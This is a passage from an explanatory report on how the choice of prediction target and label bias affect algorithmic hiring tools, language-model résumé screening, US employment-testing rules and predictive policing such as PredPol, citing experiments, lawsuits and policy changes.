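The pass rate was 37%, or about 11 extra offers for every 30 extra interviews. According to the paper's introduction, these applicants were 14% more likely to pass and 18% more likely to accept an offer than those whom the algorithm and the screeners both favoured. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. That is a crude measure of an engineer's productivity, but it does not depend on the interviewers' opinions.

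The gains came from candidates whom recruiters tended to overlook, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral or earlier experience. Interviewers rated the algorithm's choices higher for leadership and cultural fit but about the same for general aptitude. Screeners agreed with the algorithm's approval of a candidate in 85% of cases when the company told them about it, and in 60% when it did not.

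Cowgill's experiment is good evidence that a model trained on past decisions can outperform the people who made them, but weaker evidence for why it does. Cowgill reports that the largest gains came from applicants whom recruiters had treated inconsistently, but the March 2020 paper is an unfinished draft, and its section on the role of noise is only a heading. Some comparisons have blanks where the numbers should be, and the rise in accepted offers is 18% in the abstract but about 15% in the results. The experiment also gave no extra interviews to people the algorithm rejected, so it could not identify good engineers whom both the algorithm and the screeners overlooked.

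### Interviewing people to learn about them

Firms can also create useful variation on purpose. Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, submitted from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on the application alone, and only a tenth of those interviewed were hired.

The label was whether the firm would hire an applicant if it interviewed them. Because this outcome exists only for interviewees, the researchers trained their first model on the 2,617 of 48,719 applicants whom the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then simulated the model's choices among the 39,947 people who applied later, selecting as many for interview as the recruiters had.

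A firm can train such a model once and leave it alone, which Li and colleagues describe as common, but this static model is never corrected when its predictions turn out wrong. They tested an updating model, which they retrained after every 100 applicants with the results of the people it had selected. Those results can show that the model overrated someone it selected, but they provide no information about the people it rejects. If the early data contain few theatre graduates and the model gives them low scores, the firm may never select enough of them to find out whether the scores are right.

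The third model adds an exploration bonus for applicants about whom the data reveal little. It follows an upper-confidence-bound rule, which ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the list of the applicant's features, x̄ is the same list for the average applicant, and V measures how much past cases vary in those features. The bonus B is large when an applicant differs from the average in ways that are rare in the training data. It shrinks as cases accumulate because V grows.

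Suppose the model predicts that one applicant has a 12% chance of being hired if interviewed, with a B of 2 points, and another has a 9% chance, with a B of 5 points. The updating model ranks the first applicant higher because it uses only the predicted chance. The exploring model adds a bonus of 1.96 times B, so it ranks the second applicant higher, at 18.8% against 15.9%. If the firm interviews several people like the second applicant and hires none of them, the predicted chance and the bonus for similar applicants will both fall.

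| | Applicants | Recruiters' choices | Updating model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired if interviewed | not known | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Both models selected people whom the firm was far more likely to hire, but the updating model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model's estimated hiring rate was five percentage points lower, possibly because it took more chances. It still increased diversity when race, ethnicity and sex were removed from the data, with Black and Hispanic applicants making up 14% of its choices. When the researchers added a quota to the updating model so that its choices matched the mix of applicants, the estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. The quota required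 roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant in each small batch, however strong its candidates were.

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. Li and colleagues filled the gaps with the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. This works only if recruiters were not using useful information missing from the data. They probably had little such information, since they never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised forms. The firm had also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. The applicants strict recruiters chose were no more likely to be hired than those lenient recruiters chose, which suggests that the strict recruiters were not using missing information to pick better applicants.

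The hiring outcomes that the researchers could observe directly also favour the exploring model. Among applicants who were interviewed, they compared the half ranked highest by the exploring model with the half ranked highest by a model of the recruiters' preferences. The firm hired 17% of those who were only in the exploring model's top half, and 6% of those who were only in the recruiter model's top half. The researchers also examined applicants who got an interview only because they happened to draw a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those with above-average exploring scores and 6.3% of the others, a gap small enough to be chance. However, that test splits applicants at the middle of the ranking, while a firm using the model would interview only those near the top.

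The study also provides little evidence about the effects of exploration over the years. The models could learn only from people whom the real recruiters had also interviewed, and neither showed clear signs of learning in 16 months. In a simulation where Black applicants steadily became stronger candidates, the exploring model detected the change much sooner than the updating one. In other simulations, where a minority group's candidates became weaker, the exploring model selected fewer of them.

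Above all, the measure of quality is still a hiring decision. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this decision depends on managers' discretion and that managers may be biased, so they describe their results as showing whether a model can improve the firm's decisions by the firm's own standards. Exploration addresses selective labels by collecting outcomes for people the firm used to ignore, but it doesn't address label bias. If interviewers unfairly mark down Black candidates, the exploring model will interview more of them, record their unfair rejections and gradually stop choosing them.

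The label "hired" also depends on applicants' decisions, because someone who turns down an offer counts as not hired. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with "received an offer" as the label. In that analysis, less than 2% of the applicants selected by the updating model were Black or Hispanic, compared with about 15% for the exploring model. The researchers could not train a model on job performance, which the next section discusses, because only 296 people in the training data had a performance rating.

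### Recommending jobs that people want

Job-search websites, which recommend jobs to applicants, also have to choose what to predict. A site that recommends the jobs where a person is most likely to be hired may suggest work they do not want. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, ran two randomised experiments on this problem with the French public employment service.

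The researchers began with two systems. One learned from past hires which vacancies a person was likely to get, and the other compared each vacancy with the person's stated wishes and profile, including occupation, skills, location and pay. Their rankings were very different. On average, the top vacancy for hiring chances ranked 2,027th for stated wishes, and the top vacancy for stated wishes ranked 4,403rd for hiring chances.

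The researchers argue that a good recommendation has to combine the two. They value a vacancy by the expected gain from coming across it:

value = p × a × m(a)

In this formula, p is the chance of being hired after applying, a is the chance that the person would apply, and m(a) is the average benefit of getting the job among people who would want to apply. Under the paper's main assumptions, m(a) = −log(1 − a)/a, which rises with a. A system trained only on hires captures p × a but omits m(a), so it undervalues jobs that people strongly want. When few people apply to any given vacancy, m(a) stays close to 1 and the loss from omitting it is small.

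In the first experiment, in March 2022, 18,947 job seekers each saw ten vacancies. Those who saw recommendations based on their stated wishes clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies. Another system took a pool of vacancies, kept the half where the job seeker had the best chances of being hired, and sorted that half by stated wishes. It raised clicks by about 15% and received the highest ratings.

For the second experiment, in June 2023, the researchers built one system that predicted applications and another that predicted hires, with people's wishes and predicted applications among its inputs. Among 30,973 participants, both produced about twice as many applications as the system based on stated wishes. The researchers then used their formula to estimate how well off job seekers would be under each system. By that estimate, the system that predicted hires came close to the best possible ranking,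 and the one that predicted applications did nearly as well.

These benefits are calculated from a model of how people search for work. The experiments were far too small to show reliably whether anyone found a job faster, because the system based on stated wishes led to only 0.42 hires per 1,000 recommendations. The formula also leaves out crowding, which lowers each person's chances when a site sends everyone to the same attractive vacancy.

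### One vendor screening for many employers

Many employers buy screening software from vendors, so one vendor's choice of label can affect applicants across much of the labour market. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics assesses applicants with online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought.

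For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The label therefore records roughly whether someone already works for the client in that role. It depends on whom the employer hired and who stayed, and the employer can change it by choosing which employees serve as examples. Most of the random people had probably never tried the job, so they are not examples of people who failed at it.

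US regulators look for adverse impact by comparing groups' selection rates. A group's rate raises concern if it is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions together, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions attracted 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. Adverse impact occurred even though the games did not ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Pooling the positions had hidden these disparities, and the official example for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to pool data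 in the same way.

The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the label. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, which probably makes the count of affected positions too low.

The same people also tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. If the decisions had been independent, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times, given the average rejection rate of 41.8% (0.418⁴). Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a person who played badly once carried the result from one employer to the next. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

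Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment coincided about as often as chance would predict. The comparison is limited because the experimenters made their fictitious applicants equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Human recruiters who noticed the same weaknesses would also reject the same people.

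Even so, Cowgill's argument depends on inconsistent decisions, and a shared vendor removes some of that inconsistency. With many different recruiters, an unusual applicant may eventually meet one who takes a chance, and the firm learns something from the result. A model that always gives the same answer to the same application does not make such chance exceptions, and its decisions become the next model's training data.

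### Language models without a declared target

Employers can now ask a general language model to rate a résumé without training a model themselves. Developers train such a model to predict text, then adjust its answers using human ratings and other feedback. They do not give it a table of applicants that records who succeeded. The employer may list criteria in the instructions, but the model has no declared prediction target, so it is unclear which recorded outcome its score represents. Its ratings may reflect hiring advice, job advertisements, stereotypes and the developer's efforts to counter those stereotypes.

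Researchers therefore test these models from the outside, usually by changing the name on otherwise identical résumés. An, Huang, Lin and Tai did this with about 361,000 résumés in a 2025 paper in PNAS Nexus. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan adapted the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, replacing the employer with a language model. They tested 14 models released over three years, using 24,024 pairs of applications for each, and found that racial bias reversed direction between generations of models. An employer could therefore change which group its screening favours by installing an update, without changing its instructions or its idea of a good applicant.

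Tests of this kind show whether a name changes the score, but not whether the score predicts anything useful. A model that rated everyone at random would pass. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared the accuracy of several language models with that of a model built for hiring, and judged the language models' performance decent. But measuring accuracy still requires choosing an outcome as the label, and if that outcome is a past hiring decision, the most accurate model is the one that best reproduces recruiters' decisions.

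### Mobley v. Workday

A California lawsuit is testing who is legally responsible when a vendor's software screens applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening tools, that all of them rejected him, and that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

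In July 2024 the federal judge, Rita Lin, allowed the disparate impact claims to go ahead. She ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if, as Mobley alleged, they had given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In July 2025 she extended the group to people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a hiring-prediction company that Workday had bought.

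These rulings settled who could sue and on what legal theory. They did not decide whether the software discriminates, and the judge did not need to establish what outcome it was trained to predict. That outcome could matter later if Mobley proves a disparate impact, because the defence would then normally have to show that the screening relates to the job. A score that predicts only whom employers used to choose would be weak evidence of that.

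## Screening job applicants on measured job performance

An employer can train a screening model on employees' job performance instead of recruiters' past decisions. This label is closer to the intended outcome, because a recruiter's decision is only a guess about who will do the job well. But the employer has performance records only for people it hired, and someone has to decide what counts as good work. Even an exact count of a person's output may depend on how their manager treats them.

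### Five measures of performance

Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, point out that many companies lack thorough, accessible performance data, so developers often have to use whatever data the client has. The usual measures of performance differ in who produces them and what they leave out.

| Label | Who produces it | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
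| Supervisor's rating | A manager, from observation and memory | Misses work the manager doesn't see, and may reflect favouritism or prejudice |
| Output, such as items scanned per minute | Usually a computer | Misses quality and help given to colleagues, and varies with shifts and equipment |
| Sales | Customers, through what they buy | Depends on territory, on the leads a manager hands out and on customers' own prejudices |
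| Tenure (time in the job) | The employee who quits, or the employer who dismisses them | Misses how well the person worked, and counts against people who leave for something better |
| Promotion | Senior managers, often years later | Misses good work where there is no vacancy above, and repeats the managers' preferences |

Ratings can cover almost any kind of work, but Raghavan and colleagues cite research showing that they can be biased against minorities. Output and sales don't depend on anyone's opinion of the employee, but a manager often decides who works the quiet shift or gets the best customers. Data on tenure are easy to obtain because every payroll records it. But if colleagues drive women out of a workshop, a model trained on tenure will predict that women leave sooner, and the employer will hire fewer of them.

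### Job tests and managers who overrule them

Tenure is a more natural label where staff turnover is expensive. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, used it to study 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Applicants answered online questions about their skills, their personality and how they would behave in situations at work. The test's developer had compared earlier employees' answers with their later performance, and used the results to grade applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the grades but could still hire anyone they wanted.

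The firms introduced the test at different locations on different dates, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 15% longer.

The researchers then looked at exceptions, in which a manager passed over an applicant with a better grade for one with a worse grade. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something useful that the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better employees. Green applicants who were first passed over and later hired also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired before them.

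A manager might reasonably choose a faster worker who is likely to leave sooner. At the firms that recorded hourly output, the researchers found no sign that managers were making this trade-off. They could not rule out that managers were choosing people for unrecorded qualities, such as a friendly manner. Still, the study suggests that many managers would do better if they overruled a performance-based score less often.

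### Predicting the performance of police officers and teachers

In *Productivity and Selection of Human Capital with Machine Learning*, Chalfin, Danieli and colleagues (2016) estimated what public employers could gain from such predictions. Their first example was the Philadelphia police. They used information about officers hired in the 1990s, such as military service and past dismissals or arrests, to predict who would later take part in a shooting or be accused of physical or verbal abuse. They calculated that if average officers replaced the 10% with the highest predicted risk, police shootings would fall by about 5%, though with a wide margin of error.

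The second example concerned which teachers should keep their jobs after a trial period. The label was how much a teacher's students improved on tests, and the features included classroom observations and surveys. If average teachers replaced the 10% with the lowest predicted performance, test scores would rise by 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations, averaged over all students. This gain is small per student, but larger than the gain from using school principals' rankings to choose whom to replace.

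Both labels also depend on where an employer sends people. An officer on a dangerous beat is more likely to fire a gun than an equally careful officer on a quiet one, and a complaint enters the record only if someone makes it. The researchers called this problem task confounding. The labels leave out much of what the public wants from both jobs. An officer who avoids every confrontation will have a clean record on shootings and complaints, but may not prevent much crime.

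### How biased hiring can favour the group it harms

Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out* that training a model on employees' performance can favor even a group that managers rarely hire. If managers hire only the strongest members of that group, those employees will perform unusually well, and the model will learn to rate the whole group highly.

Suppose 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B apply with identical résumés. In interviews, managers notice things that never enter the database. These let them divide each group into four sets of 25, with an 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% chance, respectively, of doing well in the job. The two groups are equally able, with an average chance of 50%.

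Managers hire all 75 people from Group A whose chance of doing well is at least 40%, and 60% of those hired do well. The table shows how Group B's average changes under three possible labels as managers raise the minimum chance they require of its members.

| Lowest chance managers accept from Group B | Number hired from Group B | "Did well", hired people only | "Hired", all applicants | "Hired and did well", with zeros for everyone rejected |
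|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (same as Group A) | 75 | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| 60% | 50 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 80% | 25 | 80% | 25% | 20% |

Group A's averages stay at 60%, 75% and 45% throughout. A model trained on the performance of hired workers rates the groups equally if the managers treat them equally. If the managers accept only the top quarter of Group B, the model scores every Group B applicant at 80% and every Group A applicant at 60%. An employer that hired from the top of this ranking would take only Group B applicants.

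The other two labels have the opposite effect, because managers' decisions directly affect them. Group B's average falls as the managers become more biased, and the model reproduces their bias. The same hiring history can therefore help or harm a group, depending on the label and on whether the developer includes rejected applicants.

Reversing the managers' bias doesn't make the model accurate or fair. Both groups have a true average of 50%, so the model overrates both, and its error for Group B grows with the managers' bias. Group A applicants lose out although they are just as able. If managers had instead set a lower standard for Group B, its employees would have done worse on average, and the model would have given its applicants lower scores.

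Rambachan and Roth tested the mechanism on records of more than 350,000 searches by New York police during street stops from 2008 to 2013. Bias in policing has the opposite effect to bias in hiring, because biased officers search people on weaker grounds and find contraband on a smaller share of them. The researchers simulated different degrees of bias by discarding some of the searches, and withheld the officers' stated reasons from the models. As the simulated bias against African Americans rose, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer of them in the riskier half. Models that predicted who would be searched, or who would be both searched and found with contraband, placed more of them there.

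How often the reversal happens in hiring depends on whether its assumptions hold. Managers must apply a higher bar to the group but otherwise judge its members fairly well, although the reversal can still occur with some kinds of random error. They must also use information that predicts performance and is missing from the data. If managers in the example could not tell strong applicants from weak ones, their hires from Group B would do well 50% of the time however few they hired, and there would be no reversal. Hoffman and colleagues found that overruling the test led to worse hires, and Li and colleagues found that strict recruiters chose no better than lenient ones. Both findings cast some doubt on how much managers know.

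The model must also be able to distinguish the groups, directly or through other features. This matters in the United States, where the law may stop an employer from using race as a feature. If the other features reveal little about race, Rambachan and Roth show that the effect can be to widen or narrow the gap between groups. The theory also assumes that the employer measures performance without bias.

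### When biased managers lower real output

A biased manager can give an unfair rating. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) found that managers' bias also changed how minority cashiers worked in a French grocery chain, so it affected even the records that managers didn't write.

The cashiers worked with different managers on different days, and their schedules were close to random, so the researchers compared the same cashiers' work under more and less biased managers. They measured managers' bias with an Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting exercise that shows how readily someone links a group with good or bad qualities. On days with more biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, left earlier, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Majority cashiers' performance did not drop in this way.

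Psychologists dispute how well the association test measures one person's prejudice, but the managers' scores were not meaningless, because they predicted which days minority cashiers worked more slowly. The researchers found little evidence of open hostility. Biased managers seemed to interact less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort.

Averaged over all days, minority and majority cashiers performed equally well, so an employer checking its records for bias would have found no gap. But on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers did significantly better than majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the chain may have set a higher hiring standard for minority applicants, whose better work offset the harm biased managers did.

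These two effects can cancel out the reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. In the last row of the example, 80% of Group B's employees would do well under fair managers. If biased managers cut that rate by a quarter, only 60% will do well, the same as in Group A. The model will then rate the groups equally, although managers discriminate against Group B both in hiring and at work. If they cut it by more than a quarter, the model will favour Group A.

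The tills counted the items correctly, so it is hard to call this an error in the data. A model of scanning speed may correctly predict how a new cashier would do under the present managers. The employer has to decide whether that is its intended outcome, or whether it wants to predict how well an applicant would work if managers treated everyone fairly. If staff rotate between managers, it could estimate the second outcome by using only shifts with managers who get similar results from both groups. Most employers do not rotate staff this way, and those whose staff each have a single manager cannot easily tell a weak employee from a badly managed one.

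### Choosing a target that adds to the manager's judgment

Most employers use a model only to draw up a shortlist and leave the final choice to a hiring manager. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, argue that the model's prediction target should therefore depend partly on what the manager will do next. They compare three targets by how accurately a model trained on each would predict true job performance and how closely its scores would agree with the manager's.

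- Past screening scores are plentiful, but they give the firm little control over accuracy or agreement.
- Hiring managers' scores make the model agree with the manager as closely as possible.
- True performance gives the greatest accuracy but no direct control over agreement.

Screening can be redundant if the model closely agrees with the firm's managers. If a model and a manager are equally accurate, they will find better people together when they make different mistakes. Under the paper's assumptions, a firm choosing between two equally accurate models should generally pick the one that agrees less with its managers.

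Agreement also weakens a common diversity policy, shortlisting equal numbers of men and women. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply and the firm shortlists 15 of each. The shortlist then includes the top 50% of female applicants but only the top 21% of male applicants. A manager whose scores agree with the model's will rank many of those women below the men and reject them, even without any bias against women. If the manager's scores were unrelated to the model's, the women would have the same chance as the men.

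Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies to train one model to predict screeners' decisions and another to predict hiring managers' decisions. The two models' scores had an average correlation of 0.43. Across jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they made up 31% of the applicant pool. When the researchers simulated shortlists that were half women, women made up 41% of the finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, where women were 23% of applicants, they made up 36% of the finalists.

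As an alternative, they simulated a half-female shortlist of men and women whom the manager would probably rate about equally. This method produced the most diverse hires of the seven they compared, with little loss of quality.

The companies' records did not include job performance, so the researchers produced that last result by generating a "true quality" for each applicant, with a chosen correlation to the screeners' and managers' scores. Their comparison of the three targets is therefore theoretical, and they did not train a model on real performance. To use the third target, a firm would have to observe true performance, but measured performance can depend partly on the supervisor, as the French cashiers' scanning speeds did. The researchers also assume that managers won't change their behaviour once they know the firm has balanced the list.

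### Checking interview scores against later employment

Another way to judge a screening tool is to follow the applicants, including those the employer would have rejected. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, did this in a field experiment run from Monash University in Australia. In 2024 they advertised real jobs in the United States for programmers, web designers and content creators, and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to record answers to five interview questions without an interviewer present.

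Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool both scored the 1,019 interviews in the main sample. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool used only transcripts. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so it learned to predict expert ratings rather than later job performance.

About a year later, the researchers found LinkedIn profiles for roughly 80% of the applicants. The table shows the percentage-point change in an applicant's chance of each outcome associated with a score one standard deviation higher. The last two columns come from a calculation that included both scores together.

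| Outcome | AI score alone | Recruiters' score alone | AI score, with recruiters' held constant | Recruiters' score, with AI held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 | +6.8 | +0.9 |
| Work, for those who had been unemployed | +7.9 | +1.2 | +8.8 | −2.0 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 | +7.7 | −4.0 |

The AI score predicted each outcome better than the recruiters' score did, but its advantage is less certain than the table suggests. The difference was significant only at the 10% level for the first two outcomes, which the researchers had registered in advance. It was clearest for seniority, which they had not registered. Neither score predicted much, and the AI score alone explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role.

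A tool trained on human ratings can outdo human raters. One likely reason is that learning from many experts averages out their individual moods and habits, much as inconsistency among recruiters helped the algorithm in Cowgill's experiment. Avery and colleagues found signs of such habits. Recruiters' scores for later answers had correlations above 0.80 with their score for the first answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. The recruiters' scores also drifted over the day, and those given later in the day predicted employment less well.

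Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants made up 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the AI's. The researchers found no difference by sex or ethnicity in how well the scores predicted later employment, so the AI's shortlist seemed to be more diverse without being less accurate for those groups.

But the outcome measures whether applicants found a job, not how well they did it. It depends on other employers' decisions, so it may reflect their prejudices. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have found work because another employer gave them the same AI assessment. The study also has scores only for the 40% of invited applicants who completed a recorded interview, and women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to do so. If the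 format puts women off, an employer can end up with fewer of them even when the tool scores them fairly.

### How vendors validate their tools

Employers who buy a screening tool usually depend on the vendor to show that it works. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 19 vendors of algorithmic assessments to find out what each tool predicted and how the vendor had tested it. Fifteen offered some form of customised assessment, and eight built assessments from data on a client's past and current employees. These vendors generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or time in the job.

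The usual way to validate a screening tool is to test whether people with higher scores later do better on the chosen measure. Few of the vendors surveyed explained whether or how they had done this. One published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questions, but nothing similar for the algorithm that used them to recommend people who would suit a company's culture. The survey covered only what vendors made public, and they may have done more in private. It also predates the current generation of AI tools.

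Vendors that made specific claims about fairness focused on passing the four-fifths rule for adverse impact, which compares groups' selection rates. Several built a model, tested whether it selected some groups less often, removed features closely linked to sex or race if it did, and tested again. This can narrow the gap in selection rates while leaving a biased label in place. If the model was trained on ratings from supervisors who underrated women, the revised version might select more women but still rank them by how well they matched the supervisors' opinions.

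An employer that passes the four-fifths rule may also have no legal reason to examine the label. Raghavan and colleagues explain that US guidelines require an employer to validate a test only if it has an adverse impact. If a vendor has already equalised selection rates, the employer may never have to show that the score predicts good work.

### US rules on biased performance measures

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, accept three kinds of evidence that a test is valid. An employer can show that scores predict job performance, that the test reproduces part of the job, or that it measures a trait the job requires. The first kind, called criterion validity, depends on a sound measure of performance.

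To address label bias, the Guidelines say that employers should consider possible bias both when they choose a performance measure and when they apply it. Supervisors' ratings are subjective, so employers should design the rating forms and instructions carefully. They should look for anything that would unfairly change one group's performance scores, especially when groups differ significantly in measured performance. They should also keep test scores from influencing supervisors' ratings, because otherwise a test could appear to predict ratings that it had helped to produce. Some measures, including production rate, absenteeism and length of service, need less supporting analysis if the employer can show that they matter to the job.

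These rules would be more likely to reveal a supervisor's unfair ratings than the problem Glover and colleagues found. The grocery chain's minority and majority cashiers had equal average output, so the warning about group differences would not have applied. Output and attendance are also among the measures that face looser requirements under the Guidelines.

The federal government is now abandoning this framework. In an opinion dated 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of that law. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reported that the opinion called the validation process "incomprehensible" and far more demanding than the law. According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC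 Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), employers would need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose under the principles proposed in its place, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.

The opinion does not change the law that courts apply. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advised employers that they can still be liable for disparate impact. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* noted that private plaintiffs can still sue and that the Guidelines remained codified after the opinion. But a 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

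The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, though agencies must still use job-related procedures based on sound job analysis. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the change took effect on 31 July and is likely to have limited practical impact on private employers. The EEOC may rescind the Guidelines altogether. National Law Review reported that the commission's regulatory agenda includes a proposal to do so, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent a proposed rescission of its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review.

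Rescission would leave Title VII in place but remove the federal instructions for employers to check their performance measures for bias. If courts also accepted the Justice Department's view of aptitude tests, an employer would seldom have to show what its screening score predicts.

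## Forecasting where crime will happen from police records

Police records do not include every crime. Police learn of an offence when an officer comes across it or someone reports it, and the chance of either varies from one neighbourhood to another. Forecasting software is trained on these incomplete records, and police use its forecasts to decide where to patrol, which can create a feedback loop.

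Much of the research concerns PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed from a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks. They released it in 2011, according to The Markup, a US news organisation that later analysed its forecasts. PredPol rates places rather than individual people, whom some other police software rates.

### How the forecasts work

PredPol divides a city into boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) on each side. For every shift it estimates how much crime each box will have, and officers receive a map of the boxes with the highest estimates. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the formula as

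λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the predicted rate of crime in box n at time t, and μₙ is the box's usual rate. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. The number θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, for example because a burglar comes back, and ω controls how quickly the increase fades.

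Suppose a box usually has 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A new burglary raises the predicted rate by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, to 0.03 a day. After a week, about half of that increase has gone.

The formula uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, with no information about residents. But it includes only recorded crimes, so a burglary that nobody reports does not affect the forecast and is also missing from any test of the forecast against police data.

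In a Pittsburgh field experiment, a simple moving average of each area's past crime captured more crime than models like PredPol's (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*). Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used a model that also counted recent juvenile arrests and residents on probation or parole, so its forecasts depended more directly on earlier police work.

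### Arrests, discoveries and reports

The intended outcome is where crime will happen if police do not send extra patrols. Developers can use three main types of record as a proxy.

| Record | How an incident enters it | What affects the count besides crime |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Police identify a suspect and take them into custody | Where officers patrol, which offences they pursue and whom they choose to arrest |
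| Incidents police discover | An officer sees an offence or finds evidence of one | Where officers patrol, and how often they stop and search people |
| Crimes victims report | A victim or witness contacts the police, who record the complaint | Fear of reprisals, trust in the police, and whether officers accept the complaint |

The records available depend largely on the type of crime. A burglary victim may call the police, but people who possess drugs rarely report it, so most drug offences are recorded only if an officer finds them.

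*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) explains that a crime can also be missing from police records because the victim did not contact the police or because the police did not record the complaint. The paper cites research on Kensington in which police usually accepted complaints from middle-class residents but tended to reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. It treats the two causes as one because police forces almost never release the data needed to separate them.

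### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with a separate estimate of drug use there. They simulated a set of residents matching the city's demographics, called a synthetic population, and used a national health survey to estimate how many of those residents used drugs.

In 2010, the police made most of their drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where residents are largely non-white and have low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Drug use, as estimated from survey data, was spread much more evenly and varied mostly with population density.

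Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records to see which places it would have flagged each day of 2011. No officer acted on these forecasts. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races. Lum and Isaac wrote that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

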